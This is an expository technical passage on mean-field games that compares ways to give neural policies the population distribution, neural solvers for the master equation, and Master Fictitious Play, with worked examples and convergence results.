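A population-dependent policy can receive the mean field as a list of the share of agents in each state, an image, a sample of agents' positions or a few summary numbers. Some of these inputs make training easier, and some discard information the agents need.

### Histograms

With finitely many states, the simplest input is a histogram, which lists the share of the population in each state and so represents the distribution exactly. Perrin and colleagues passed the histogram as a flat list to a fully connected network. The network learned a good population-dependent policy on a line of 32 cells but not on a 16×16 grid.

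Perrin and colleagues think the flat list probably failed because it ignores the geometry of the grid. If the list runs row by row, cell 1 is next to cells 2 and 17 on the grid, but the network has to learn this from data. A first layer of 128 units would need 32,768 weights for the histogram alone, and what it learned about a dense patch in one corner would not carry over to the other corners.

A convolutional network solved the problem. Such networks, common in image processing, slide small filters across a picture. A 3×3 filter applies the same nine weights at every position, so it responds to a dense patch wherever the patch is. The agent's position enters as a second image of the same size, with a one in her cell and zeros elsewhere. Perrin and colleagues suggest that matching the two inputs makes it easier for the network to give them equal importance.

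Wu and colleagues used flat histograms on 11×11 grids and found convolution unnecessary, though they say it might improve performance. Benjamin and Abate also used flat histograms, on 10×10 grids. These results don't contradict the failure on the larger grid, because the games and training algorithms also differed. A fully connected network ignores which cells are neighbours even on a one-dimensional grid, so the number of cells may matter more than the number of dimensions. A flat histogram is a reasonable first choice for about a hundred cells, and convolution is worth trying if the histogram fails.

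Convolution also relies on distance in the image roughly matching travel distance. In a building with several rooms, two cells on either side of a wall are adjacent in the image but may be a long walk apart. A road network may not fit on a grid at all.

A continuous state space can be divided into bins. *Mean-field neural networks* (2022) replaces the population's density with one that is constant within each bin, and proves a universal approximation theorem for networks that take the bin values as input. Such theorems guarantee that a good enough network exists, but not that training will find it. The input doesn't show where people are within a bin, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the dimension. With 20 bins per axis, there are 400 bins in two dimensions and 160,000 in four.

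### Samples of agents

Instead of counting people in bins, one can feed in the positions x₁, …, x_N of a sample of agents. An ordinary network could give different answers when the same positions arrive in a different order, and even ten agents have more than 3.6 million orderings. The DeepSets architecture rules this out by averaging over the agents:

output = ψ( x, (1/N) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) ).

A network φ turns each sampled position into a list of k numbers, called features. A second network ψ takes the average of these features over the sample, together with the agent's own state x, and returns, for example, a value for each action. Neither network grows with N. A sum would also not depend on the order of the sampled positions, but doubling the number of agents everywhere would then change the input to ψ, even though the mean field would stay the same.

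Several other representations are special cases of this average. If φ(xᵢ) is a vector with a one in the agent's cell and zeros elsewhere, the average is the histogram, and if φ(xᵢ) = (xᵢ, xᵢ²), it gives the first two moments. In general, the network learns φ during training. *Mean-field neural networks* applies the same idea directly to distributions by replacing the sample average of φ with an integral, and proves an approximation theorem for this form too.

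*DeepSets and their derivative networks for solving symmetric PDEs* (Germain, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) compared DeepSets with ordinary networks on functions that do not depend on the order of their inputs. The results depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer. For one function of the average of 100 inputs, DeepSets with the common ReLU activation reached the target error of 0.00001 in about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary ReLU networks needed at least 12,500. With the other two activation functions, the best ordinary networks reached that target faster than DeepSets. For a rapidly varying function of 1,000 inputs, the mean squared error was about 0.00009 for DeepSets and at least 0.0045 for ordinary networks with the same activation function.

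These were single runs, and in the tests with 100 inputs DeepSets also had larger layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ignoring order. Germain and colleagues mainly apply the networks to a cooperative control problem. Their tests measure how well the networks fit known functions, which is easier than finding an equilibrium.

They also tested PointNet, which takes the maximum of each feature instead of the average. It did better only when the target depended on the largest input. Using the maximum is a serious flaw for a mean field because the result doesn't reflect how many agents share a position. In the two-location game, it gives the same result whether 90% or 10% of the population is at L.

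Germain and colleagues' approximation theorem for DeepSets uses N + 1 features for N agents. Far fewer may be enough when rewards and transitions depend on the population in a simple way, but the theorem doesn't give a smaller number for such cases.

Sampling adds its own error. If 60% of a large population is at L, the share in a random sample of 100 agents is typically off by about five percentage points. In the one-round location game, nobody should move when 60% are at L, but a policy that receives 65% as its input makes agents at L leave with probability 0.08. A sample of 10,000 cuts the typical error to half a percentage point. If the population has only 100 agents and the policy receives all their positions, there is no sampling error.

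### Moments and other summaries

In the bank model, a network can take the population mean as input instead of the whole distribution without losing any relevant information. Hu and Laurière note that the same approach works whenever a fixed set of summary statistics contains all the relevant information. Training still requires estimating these statistics, for example by simulating a large population under many sequences of common shocks.

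When a summary is not exact, two distributions can share the same summary but require different actions. Suppose agents occupy three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3. Each agent may move once to a neighbouring cell, for a penalty of 0.2, and then receives a penalty equal to the share of the population in its final cell. The mean position is 2 both when everyone starts in cell 2 and when the population is spread evenly. In equilibrium, 53% of agents leave cell 2 in the first case and nobody moves in the second. A policy that reads only the agent's cell and the mean must use the same probabilities in both cases. If agents in cell 2 leave with probability 0.53 and the others stay, the policy's exploitability is zero for the concentrated population but 0.127 for the evenly spread one. If everyone stays in place, its exploitability is 0.8 for the concentrated population.

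More training can't fix this, because the input is the same in both cases. Adding the variance to the input fixes it, since the variance is 0 for the concentrated crowd and 2/3 for the other. But identifying every distribution on a line of d cells can take up to d − 1 moments, which is as many numbers as a histogram needs. High moments are also numerically awkward, since on a line of 32 cells the 31st power of a position can exceed 10⁴⁶.

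An incomplete summary is still good enough if the distributions it fails to distinguish require the same actions or never occur in practice. The economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith used this kind of approximation when they had households forecast the economy from average capital instead of the whole distribution of wealth.

If the state is continuous and one-dimensional, the policy can instead receive quantiles of the distribution. *Quantile and moment neural networks for learning functionals of distributions* (2023) feeds a network K evenly spaced quantiles, which for K = 3 are the two quartiles and the median. It proves that enough quantiles and a suitable network can achieve any required accuracy for distributions with a density on a bounded interval. Quantiles lie close together where the population is dense, whereas fixed bins may be mostly empty. But quantiles reveal little about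 small groups. With K = 3, the richest 1% of households could double their wealth without changing any of the three quantiles.

### Learning from a compressed mean field

A summary can be as coarse as a traffic map that shows only green, amber or red. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, studied what happens when agents learn from such signals. In their games, a finite number of players each observe their own state and one of the following:

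- the state of every player;
- the mean field;
- a compressed signal f(μ) that takes one of k values;
- nothing else.

Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is justified if she sees the mean field and the others all use the same policy, which depends only on their current observations. Her own state and the mean field then contain everything she needs to predict what comes next, so she faces a standard Markov decision process.

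If the other players' policies differ from one another, the mean field may not be enough to predict the next distribution. Suppose one player always stays where she is and another always moves. Swapping their positions leaves the mean field unchanged but leads to a different distribution at the next step. Compressing the mean field can hide relevant differences even when everyone uses the same policy. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that, in general, the agent then faces a partially observed problem, in which her past observations could also help her predict the future.

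In the two-location game, compressing the distribution can make the policy exploitable. Suppose the policy receives only a signal of whether the share at L is above 0.6, below 0.4 or in between. Shares of 0.7 and 0.9 produce the same signal, but agents at L should leave with probability 0.14 at the first share and 0.33 at the second. If agents at R stay put, the best compromise is to leave with probability 0.295, which gives an exploitability of about 0.044 in both cases.

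When players observe the mean field, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that some memoryless policies form an equilibrium from every initial state, which is a finite-population counterpart of a master policy. When players observe only a compressed signal, the learning algorithm's action values still converge under mild conditions while the players' policies stay fixed. But these values are "subjective", meaning that they would be correct if the signal were a complete description of the state. A player may therefore find her policy satisfactory by these values even though another policy would earn her more.

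Yongacoglu and colleagues also give an algorithm in which each agent keeps its policy if it looks nearly optimal by the agent's own estimates, and otherwise tries another. When agents observe the mean field, the algorithm drives play towards a subjective equilibrium, where every agent's policy passes this test. When they observe only a compressed signal of the mean field, the proof requires an additional assumption about subjective equilibria.

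### Estimating the mean field from local counts

So far, someone has had to supply the agents with the mean field or a summary of it. A navigation app could do this for drivers, but a robot in a swarm may see only its surroundings. Benjamin and Abate let agents estimate the distribution for themselves. Their method uses a visibility graph, which links states from which agents can see each other, and a communication network, which links agents who can exchange messages. Agents also know the total population size N. At each time step:

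1. Each agent counts the people in every cell she can see, including empty cells, and marks the other cells as unknown.
2. She exchanges counts with her neighbours on the communication network and uses theirs to fill in cells that she could not see. Agents can repeat this step to pass information further.
3. She divides the counts by N and spreads the uncounted agents evenly over the cells that are still unknown.
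4. She chooses an action based on her own state and this estimate.

Suppose that 500 agents occupy a 10×10 grid. An agent counts 300 people in 20 cells, and her neighbours report 50 more in another 10 cells. She spreads the remaining 150 people evenly over the 70 unknown cells, about 0.4% of the population in each. If all 150 are actually in one cell, that cell holds 30% of the population, and her policy receives a distribution that is much more spread out than the real one.

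Agents exchange the counts rather than their finished estimates, so one agent's guesses do not spread through the network. If visibility depends on the individual agents rather than their locations, two neighbours may have seen different agents in the same cell. In that case, Benjamin and Abate have agents exchange identity numbers to avoid counting anyone twice. Both versions assume accurate observations. For noisy counts, Benjamin and Abate suggest averaging the neighbours' reports. They also propose replacing the even spread with a forecast from the previous step's estimate.

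### Learning from one uninterrupted run

Benjamin and Abate also want agents to learn while the system is running, without a simulator that can reset the population. The game has an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. Each agent has her own Q-network, and learning repeats the following cycle:

1. All agents act for a fixed number of steps and record their observations, actions and rewards.
2. Each agent updates her network from her own records, using a form of online mirror descent.
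3. The agents act for some further steps to estimate the return σ of their new policies.
4. Each agent sends her network and its σ to her neighbours, then adopts one of the networks she has received or keeps her own. The probability of choosing a network is proportional to exp(σ/τ), so a small temperature τ strongly favours the highest estimate.

The next cycle starts from the population's current distribution. No one can place the population in a new starting distribution, so the agents learn only about distributions that the run visits. A policy may therefore perform well throughout the run without being a master policy.

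The paper compares these networked agents with two alternatives. Independent agents neither observe nor communicate with one another. The central learner sees the true mean field, but it learns from only one agent's experience and gives the resulting policy to everyone. Benjamin and Abate prove that the networked population's policy has a higher expected return after an update than the central learner's if all networked agents end up with the same policy and the estimates σ rank the policies correctly. This is because the central learner in effect takes one of the updated policies at random, while networked agents tend to adopt those with high estimates. A central learner that compared several candidate updates could gain the same advantage.

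The ranking assumption is much more plausible in coordination games, where agents gain by doing what others do. The estimate σ measures how a policy performs while other agents use different ones, but the theorem depends on how it would perform if everyone adopted it. The two can be very different in a game with crowding. In the one-round location game with 90% of the population at L, an agent who leaves while everyone else stays gets −0.3, compared with −0.9 for those who stay. If everyone at L leaves with her, they all get −1.2.

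### How well did local estimates work?

Benjamin and Abate tested population-dependent policies with 500 agents on a 10×10 grid. They tried several communication and visibility ranges, which they set as fractions of the grid's diagonal, and allowed one round of communication per step. They ran each setting ten times on two coordination tasks:

- **Evading a shark.** A shark moves towards the most crowded cell, apart from a 1% chance of a random step. Agents earn more when they are far from it and close together.
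- **Pushing an object.** Agents try to move an object to the edge of the grid. It tends to move away from the side with the most agents, so they need to gather on the same side.

Networked agents got significantly higher returns than independent agents in both tasks, at every range. They did about as well as the central learner at evading the shark and appeared to do better at pushing the object. Giving agents the true mean field instead of local estimates made little difference, though it slightly raised returns in the pushing task at short ranges. The networked agents' advantage over independent ones therefore probably comes mostly from sharing policies.

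The small effect of the true mean field could mean that the local estimates were accurate, or that the policies made little use of the distribution. Training a state-only policy on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Estimation may also be easier in these tasks than in others, because agents who gather in one place can count most of the population at short range, and the shark's position, which every agent knows, gives a clue to where the crowd is. A task with several large groups that cannot see each other would be a harder test.

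Exploitability is less informative in these experiments. To estimate it, Benjamin and Abate froze every other agent's policy and trained one agent for another 50 cycles, then compared its best return over ten more cycles with the others' average. This training may not find a best response, and the estimates were sometimes negative, although true exploitability can't be. In a coordination game, an agent also has little to gain by changing its policy alone, even when the whole population is doing badly, because it can't push the object by itself. In the shark task, the exploitability estimates favoured the central learner, although its returns were similar to those of the networked agents.

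The paper's larger experiments used state-only policies, so they test policy sharing but not estimating the mean field. On a 100×100 grid, networked agents earned more than both alternatives when they had to gather anywhere or agree on one of four targets. They also earned more in a task that rewarded agents for spreading out, which suggests sharing policies can help outside coordination games, though the paper has no corresponding test for population-dependent policies.

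### Which input to use

| Situation | Input | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| About a hundred discrete states or fewer | flat histogram | nothing, but the network has to learn which states are close |
| A larger grid | histogram with a convolutional network | nothing, but walls can make the image misleading |
| Continuous state in one dimension | bins or quantiles | detail within bins or between quantiles |
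| Continuous state in several dimensions, or a varying number of agents | sample of agents with DeepSets | whatever the learned features miss, plus sampling error |
| A few numbers determine rewards, transitions and their own future values | those numbers | nothing relevant |
| Agents see only their surroundings | local counts shared with neighbours | crowds that nobody nearby can see |
| Agents see only a public signal, such as a price | the signal and its history, with a recurrent network | differences that the signal's history does not reveal |

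## Solving the finite-horizon master equation when the model is known

When formulas for the rewards and transitions are available, one can solve the master equation without data from play. One starts from the terminal reward and can check the equation at any distribution in the simplex, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. A grid is enough for two or three states, but researchers use neural networks when there are more.

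### Grids and fixed points

In the continuous-time two-location game, the advantage w(t, m) of being at R satisfies, for m above 1/2,

∂ₜw = w²/2 − (2m − 1) + m w ∂ₘw.

A finite-difference method stores w at m = 0.50, 0.51, …, 1.00 and goes back in time in small steps of length h. The first step back from w = 0 at the end of the game gives w = h(2m − 1). After that, the method has to estimate the slope ∂ₘw using the grid point below m, because agents are leaving L and the value at m depends on what happens at lower shares.

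With shares in hundredths, a full grid has 5,151 points for three states, 176,851 for four and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 15.

Discrete time adds another calculation, because the next mean field depends on the policy that agents choose now. Mishra, Vasal and Vishwanath's approach therefore solves a fixed-point problem for each distribution at each time step. Given the values at time n + 1, one looks for a policy π at each grid distribution μ that is a best response when the population moves to φ(μ, π). The new distribution usually falls between grid points, so one has to interpolate its value. With 11 states, shares in tenths and 50 time steps, this means solving about 9.2 million fixed-point problems, and plain alternation can cycle in any of them, as it did in the two-room game.

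### One network per time step

Cohen and colleagues replace the grid with neural networks in two ways. Their deep backward method divides the horizon into N short intervals and trains a separate network for the start of each interval. The terminal reward g is used in place of a network at the final time, so training begins one step before the end and moves backward.

Let Vᵢ be the network in training for time tᵢ, and V̂ᵢ₊₁ the finished network for the next time. The loss is

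Lᵢ = max over x and μ of | V̂ᵢ₊₁(x, μ') − Vᵢ(x, μ) + Δt · Hᵢ(x, μ) |,

where

Hᵢ(x, μ) = F(x, μ) + max_λ [ r(x, λ) + Σ_y λ_y (Vᵢ(y, μ) − Vᵢ(x, μ)) ].

Hᵢ consists of the terms that the master equation shares with an ordinary Bellman equation. μ' is the population distribution at time tᵢ₊₁ if the population starts from μ and everyone uses the best jump rates under Vᵢ. Solving an ordinary differential equation forward over the interval gives μ'. The loss is zero when the value at the start of the interval equals the value at the end plus what the agent gains in between.

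The next network, with its weights held fixed, supplies the value on arrival. The method evaluates this network at μ' instead of μ, so the loss already accounts for everyone else's movement and needs no derivative with respect to the population.

In the two-location game with Δt = 0.1, suppose 90% of the population is at L two steps before the end. The advantage of being at R is about 0.156, so agents leave L at that rate and the share there falls to 0.886. The loss compares the current value at 0.9 with the next network's value at 0.886.

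The method can't check every μ, so it samples distributions uniformly from the simplex by drawing d independent exponential random numbers and dividing each by their sum. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce a smoothed maximum of the errors over the sample. This avoids the narrow coverage of training on equilibrium flows, but when there are many states, uniform sampling rarely produces concentrated distributions. With 15 states, fewer than one in a thousand samples has more than half the population in a single state. If real populations often start in one place, it would be sensible to add such distributions to the sample.

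The networks are trained backward from the end of the game, so errors in the later ones pass to all the earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues found that training the network closest to the end for longer than the others improved the results near the start.

### One network for the whole equation

The second method adapts the deep Galerkin method, which Sirignano and Spiliopoulos introduced for other differential equations. It substitutes a single network V(t, x, μ), which takes time as an input, into the master equation and measures the residual e(t, x, μ), the amount by which the two sides differ. The loss is the maximum of |e(t, x, μ)| + |V(T, x, μ) − g(x, μ)| over all times, states and distributions. Automatic differentiation gives the derivatives in the equation exactly. Training requires differentiating once more, with respect to the weights. The computation remains manageable because the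 equation has only first derivatives in t and μ, whereas common noise would add second derivatives.

Earlier versions, including one by Laurière, minimised the mean square of the residual. The mean square can be small even when the residual is large in some region. For example, if the residual is 1 on one input in ten thousand and 0 on the rest, the mean square is only 0.0001, but a population that starts where the residual is large would still follow the wrong policy. A small maximum residual rules this out and lets Cohen and colleagues prove that the value is accurate everywhere.

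### From a small loss to an accurate value

Both methods come with two kinds of theorem. One shows that some network makes the loss as small as desired, up to a time-step error in the backward method. The other shows that any network with a small loss is close to the true master value function V in the supremum norm, which is the largest error over all inputs. The theorems share these assumptions:

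- Agents choose jump rates from a bounded interval, and the population does not affect transitions.
- The reward splits into r(x, λ) + F(x, μ). The best rates are unique, and the agent's maximisation problem is smooth and strongly curved.
- F and g have Lipschitz derivatives in μ and satisfy the weak form of Lasry-Lions monotonicity.

For the deep Galerkin method, the largest error in the value is at most a constant times the largest residual. For the backward method, it is at most

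C (1/N + N ε),

where ε is the largest loss of any of the N networks. More steps reduce the first term but give errors more chances to accumulate. To halve both terms, one has to double the number of steps and make each network's loss four times smaller.

Since the master equation has no comparison principle, the proofs use the forward-backward system. For the deep Galerkin method, suppose a population starts at μ₀ and everyone uses the best rates under the trained network V̂. Let μ̂(t) be the resulting flow and let v(t, x) = V̂(t, x, μ̂(t)). Because V̂ nearly satisfies the master equation, v nearly satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation along μ̂. The pair (v, μ̂) is therefore an approximate version of the equilibrium values and flow, (u, μ). Let E be the largest residual, B the largest distance between the two flows and A the largest difference between the values.

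1. Follow the sum Σₓ (v − u)(μ̂ − μ) over time. It starts at zero because both populations start at μ₀. Monotonicity fixes the sign of the terms with F and g. What remains shows that S, the total squared error in the value differences between states, is at most of order E·B.
2. The flows separate only because the jump rates differ, and the rates depend on those value differences. Hence B is at most of order √S, and so of order √(E·B). This is possible only if B is at most of order E.
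3. The Bellman equation then bounds A by a multiple of B + E, and therefore by a multiple of E.

At the starting time, v − u equals the network's error at μ₀. The argument works for every starting time and distribution, so it bounds the error everywhere. Step 1 uses monotonicity the same way as the proof that the equilibrium is unique.

The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so a loss of 0.001 does not translate into a numerical error bound. They also require the true maximum loss, whereas training uses the maximum over a sample. For the backward method, Cohen and colleagues prove that with K sampled distributions and d states, the expected difference between the two maxima is at most of order K^(−1/(d−1)). With 15 states, halving that bound takes 16,384 times as many samples.

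### Experiments with up to 15 states

The main test is a game that lasts half a unit of time. Agents choose a rate λ between 1 and 3 for jumping to each of the other states. They incur a penalty of 4(λ − 2)² for each rate, plus a running penalty equal to the share of the population in their own state. All networks had four layers of 60 units and ran on ordinary processors.

The two-state game has no known formula for its solution, so Cohen and colleagues checked the computed solutions in other ways. The computed value was close to zero at the end of the game, as it should be, and it fell as an agent's own state became more crowded. The two methods agreed on average when the backward method used at least 50 time steps. With fewer steps, the backward method's error grew towards the start of the game.

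In higher-dimensional experiments, with up to 15 states, the run time the backward method needed to reach a given loss grew at about the same rate as the number of states. The deep Galerkin method's run time to reach the same loss grew faster. The paper gives these relative increases but no training times in hours or table of errors.

This game is a mild test of equilibrium computation, though. If everyone simply jumps at rate 2, an agent who starts in state x expects a total charge of

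1/(2d) + (μ(x) − 1/d)(1 − e^(−2d))/(4d).

With two states, the largest possible difference between the states is about 0.123, which only raises the best jump rate from 2 to 2.015. With 15 states, the difference is at most 0.017 and the best rate is about 2.002. Agents hardly react to one another, and the value is nearly linear in the share at the agent's own state. The experiment shows that the networks can handle 15 inputs, but not that they can find a complicated equilibrium in 15 dimensions.

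Players interact more in the cybersecurity game. Computer owners are in one of four states, according to whether they pay for protection and whether malware has infected their computer. Their only choice is whether to try to switch protection on or off. The game has two features that the theorems don't cover. The population affects transitions, because infected computers infect others, and the best switching rate jumps when the values of two states cross.

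Even so, the deep Galerkin method appears to work on this game. Cohen and colleagues plotted its population flows and values against those of a finite-difference solver, which had to be rerun for each starting distribution. They compared the two on all 35 starting distributions whose shares are multiples of a quarter, and concluded that one network had learned the solution for any start. They did not give a numerical error for the comparison.

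### Learning a family of games from solved examples

Both methods have to be rerun if the reward function changes. *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games* (Hofgard, Cohen and Laurière, 2026) trains one network for a family of games whose terminal rewards depend on k parameters κ. Operator learning means fitting a map from an equation's data, here the starting distribution and the terminal reward, to its solution.

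Their method draws random pairs (μ₀, κ) and solves the forward-backward system for each by Picard iteration, which alternates between solving the value equation and the population equation until neither solution changes. It then picks a random time t from each solution and trains the network to predict the values in all states from (t, μ₀, κ). This is ordinary regression, so the method never computes a residual and the loss needs no derivatives with respect to the population.

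The examples can be no more accurate than the solver that produces them. Plain Picard iteration converged in both games that Hofgard and colleagues tested, but it can diverge in others. The usual remedy is to mix the new population flow with the previous one. In a linear-quadratic test where plain iteration failed, Laurière restored convergence by giving the previous flow a weight of 0.1, but a weight of 0.01 was too small.

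For the cybersecurity game, the family varied a terminal penalty for infection between 0 and 10. A network trained on 2,000 examples gave values and population flows close to the directly computed ones for random starts and penalties. The second family adds a terminal charge of κ(x) + μ(x) to the quadratic game, with each κ(x) between 0 and 1. This gives agents more reason to move than in the original game. Training on a single graphics processor took a few minutes:

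| States | Training examples | Training time (seconds) | Loss on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,000 | 233 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 220 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 220 | 0.0053 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 374 | 0.0208 |

With more than ten states, training became unstable and generating enough examples took too long. A simpler network that returned the values at ten fixed times, instead of taking time as an input, still worked with 20 states and 20,000 examples.

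Hofgard and colleagues also prove that, under monotonicity, the expected squared error after n examples is at most of order n^(−1/(d+k+4)) log n, apart from errors in training. For the ten-state family, d and k are both 10, so halving the bound would take more than 16 million times as many examples. The experimental results were much better than this worst case.

The trained network returns the value at time t along the flow that began at μ₀. It is not quite a master value function, because the current mean field is not one of its inputs. If a blocked exit diverts the crowd halfway through the game, the network still gives values for the original flow. One could fix this by adding the length of the game to the parameters. Time t is equivalent to the start of a game of length T − t, so an agent could enter the current mean field as a new starting distribution.

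### Crowds in continuous space

The finite-state methods describe the population by listing the share of agents in each state, which is impossible when positions are continuous. *A Measure-Consistent Operator Learning Method for Infinite-Dimensional Master Equations* (Wang, Liu and Liang, 2026) instead represents the population by sampled positions ξ₁, …, ξ_N. As in DeepSets, the value depends on these positions only through the average z of their features φ(ξᵢ).

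The difficulty is the derivative D_μV, the effect of pushing the people at y a short distance. One could train a second network for it, but nothing would force the two networks to agree. With averaged features, the derivative follows from the value network itself:

D_μV(t, x, μ, y) = Σₖ (∂V/∂zₖ) ∇φₖ(y).

A push at y changes each average feature according to the slope of φₖ at y, and ∂V/∂zₖ gives the resulting change in value. For the squared population mean M², with position as the only feature, the formula gives 2M, as before. The same sampled positions approximate the integrals in Lions's equation. Training minimises the mean squared residual, but this method has no theorem like that of Cohen and colleagues that bounds the largest error when the loss is small.

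Wang and colleagues first chose rewards for which the equation's solution has a known formula. In one dimension, their method had much smaller errors than a version with a separate network for the derivative. In two dimensions, the variety of training distributions mattered most. Drawing 100 distributions at each step from a pool of 10,000 gave a relative error of 0.5% after 2.9 hours on a graphics processor. Reusing the same 100 throughout took about as long and gave an error of 2.2%. The derivative was less accurate than the value, with errors of about 4% in the one case they examined.

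They also compared the network with a separate finite-difference solution for a crowd on a circle. The relative error along the equilibrium flow was 1.8%, even though the training distributions came from a random generator rather than from solved games. The comparison used only one initial distribution, with a gently varying density, so it is weaker evidence about sharply concentrated crowds. The method also reproduced the known policy of the bank model with common noise, where the residual includes second derivatives with respect to the population distribution.

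### Why discounting needs an extra condition

Without a terminal reward, the master equation of a discounted infinite-horizon game may not determine the right solution. *On Discounted Infinite-Time Mean Field Games* (2025) shows that such master equations generally have more than one solution and gives an explicit example.

The bank model has the same problem. For the parameters used earlier, its coefficient η must satisfy η² + 0.1η = 1. The solutions are 0.951, which is the equilibrium value, and −1.051, which pushes banks away from the mean at an accelerating rate. Both make the residual exactly zero, so a network trained only to minimise the residual could converge to either. Limiting how fast the value can grow removes the wrong solution here. Solving a long finite game backward from a terminal reward of zero also leads to 0.951.

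### Choosing a method, and the price of a known model

With two or three states, a grid is simple and its error is easy to check by refining it. If there is only one known initial distribution, solving the forward-backward system once takes less computation than any of the neural methods. Otherwise, the choice depends on how the solution will be used. Judging by its run times, the backward method is better for many states, but it produces a separate network for each time step. The deep Galerkin method gives a single function for all times and avoids accumulating errors from step to step, but it requires differentiating the network. Operator learning is useful when someone needs to solve many related games and already has a reliable solver for each. For continuous space, the method of Wang and colleagues avoids dividing the space into cells.

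The finite-state master-equation methods need more than a simulator, because their losses contain an expectation over the agent's jumps and a maximum over her actions, and the methods must compute both at distributions that may never occur in practice. In the quadratic game, a formula gives the best rates. Cohen and colleagues note that without such a formula, each evaluation involves solving a separate optimisation problem, which is manageable when the penalty for acting is convex.

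A policy computed with a small loss can also be exploitable if the model is wrong. Suppose we solve the one-round two-location game exactly with a moving cost of 0.2, but moving is actually free. From a start with 90% at L, the computed policy leaves 60% there. Its exploitability in the true game is 0.12, as in the two-room game with the same final shares. Reinforcement learning can avoid this error by estimating action values from sampled rewards and transitions, but it needs samples from enough different populations.

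## Learning over an infinite horizon with fictitious play

When agents learn from sampled play, every policy update changes the action values they are trying to estimate. Fictitious play reduces this problem by having each new policy respond to the average of all earlier populations instead of the latest one. In the paper that introduced master policies, Perrin and colleagues combined fictitious play with deep reinforcement learning to train a population-dependent policy for discounted games. They call the method Master Fictitious Play.

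### Responding to the average population

G. W. Brown proposed fictitious play for ordinary games in 1951, and Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo extended it to mean-field games in 2017. For a single starting distribution, round k has three steps:

1. Find a best response πᵏ to the average flow of the earlier rounds.
2. Compute the flow μᵏ that arises when everyone uses πᵏ.
3. Update the average: μ̄ᵏ = (1 − 1/k) μ̄ᵏ⁻¹ + (1/k) μᵏ.

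In the one-round two-location game with 90% of the population starting at L, if everyone stays in the first iteration of fictitious play, the best response is for everyone at L to leave. The second flow therefore has nobody at L, and the average share there falls to 0.45. The best response to that average is for everyone to stay, so the third flow puts 0.9 at L again and the average rises to 0.6, the equilibrium share. Agents at L are now indifferent. If they stay whenever they are indifferent, the next three averages are 0.675, 0.54 and 0.6, and the average after 100 iterations is 0.603.

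The individual policies never converge, since under each one either everyone at L stays or everyone there leaves. Only their mixture approaches equilibrium. In about a third of the rounds the policy is to leave, which matches the equilibrium probability of 1/3.

### From one start to many

Master Fictitious Play keeps a separate average flow for each start in a finite training set, but it trains one policy for all of them. Each round works as follows:

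1. Train a population-dependent policy π̃ₖ to maximise one agent's reward, averaged over the training starts, while the population follows the average flow from each start.
2. Simulate a large number of agents who use π̃ₖ from each training start, and estimate the new flows.
3. Average each new flow with the earlier ones from the same start.

After K rounds, the output is a uniform mixture of π̃₁, …, π̃_K.

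The first step uses deep Q-learning, with a network that estimates Q(x, μ, a). To avoid catastrophic forgetting, every round uses all the training starts: in each episode, the algorithm picks one at random and places an agent in a state drawn from it. The population then moves along the stored average flow, whatever the agent does. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. A memory stores each step, and training draws random batches from it to move Q(x, μ, a) towards

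r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x', μ', a'),

where x' and μ' are the next state and mean field. The game never ends, so Perrin and colleagues cut it off at a horizon long enough for the population to have nearly settled.

A network that took only x and a as inputs would have to give each pair (x, a) a single value, even though the reward changes as μ changes along a flow. With μ as an input, the reward r(x, a, μ) and the transition p(x' | x, a, μ) no longer depend on time, so the agent faces a stationary problem with state (x, μ), which standard deep Q-learning can handle.

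Strictly, the problem is stationary only if μ also determines the next mean field. It does at a unique equilibrium, but it may not for an average of past flows. Perrin and colleagues note that the policy that generates such an average depends on the starting distribution and the time. Two average flows can therefore pass through the same distribution and then separate, so the network has to learn a compromise between them. This conflict should fade as the averages approach equilibrium flows.

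### The convergence theorem

Perrin and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version in which a continuous time t replaces the round number. If the rewards are separable and monotone and the transitions do not depend on the population, the mixture's exploitability, averaged over the training starts, is of order 1/t.

The proof looks at one start at a time. Let E(t) be the exploitability of the mixture from that start. The average flow moves towards the current best response at a rate of 1/t, which has two effects:

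- The mixture contains more of the best response, which closes the gap between them at a rate of E/t.
- The crowd shifts towards the states that the best response favours. By monotonicity, those states become less rewarding, so this shift cannot widen the gap.

Together they give dE/dt ≤ −E/t, so t·E(t) never increases and E(t) is at most E(1)/t. Perrin and colleagues call this a linear rate, but in optimisation that term usually means that the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. Here, t must double to halve the bound.

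*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) had already proved the same rate for a single start. The newer proof uses a separate exact best response for each start, so it amounts to showing that several ordinary runs of fictitious play each converge. It doesn't cover the error from using one network for all the starts, or guarantee anything for a start outside the training set. Even within the training set, exploitability at one start can be much higher than the average. With four starts, an average of 0.01 is compatible with 0.04 at one of them.

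Real algorithms also work in discrete rounds. The 2020 paper conjectures that exploitability falls as 1/√k in monotone games, where k is the number of rounds. For continuous potential games, *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) proves this rate by treating fictitious play as an optimisation method. Each best response maximises an approximation of the planner's objective, and averaging moves the population part of the way towards the maximiser. Under this guarantee, reducing exploitability by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many rounds.

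Less is known about games without a potential. *Learning Regularized Monotone Graphon Mean-Field Games* (2023) gives what it describes as the first convergence rate for a discrete-time algorithm under monotonicity alone, but the algorithm is a form of mirror descent, not fictitious play. In their 2026 survey, Guo and Laurière still list additional regularity assumptions for fictitious play to converge in monotone games. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) leaves open whether displacement monotonicity is enough without a potential.

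### Two experiments with unfamiliar crowds

Perrin and colleagues tested the method on two games with the separable monotone rewards and population-independent transitions that the theorem assumes. In the first, agents try to spread out along a row of 32 cells. They can step left, step right or stay, and they receive a reward of −log μ(x) − |a|/32. The training set contains four Gaussian crowds with the same width and different centres. The policy is also trained on the distributions that arise along the flows.

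The second is a version of the beach bar game on a 16×16 grid, with the bar in the centre and no common noise. The network takes the population as input in the form of an image.

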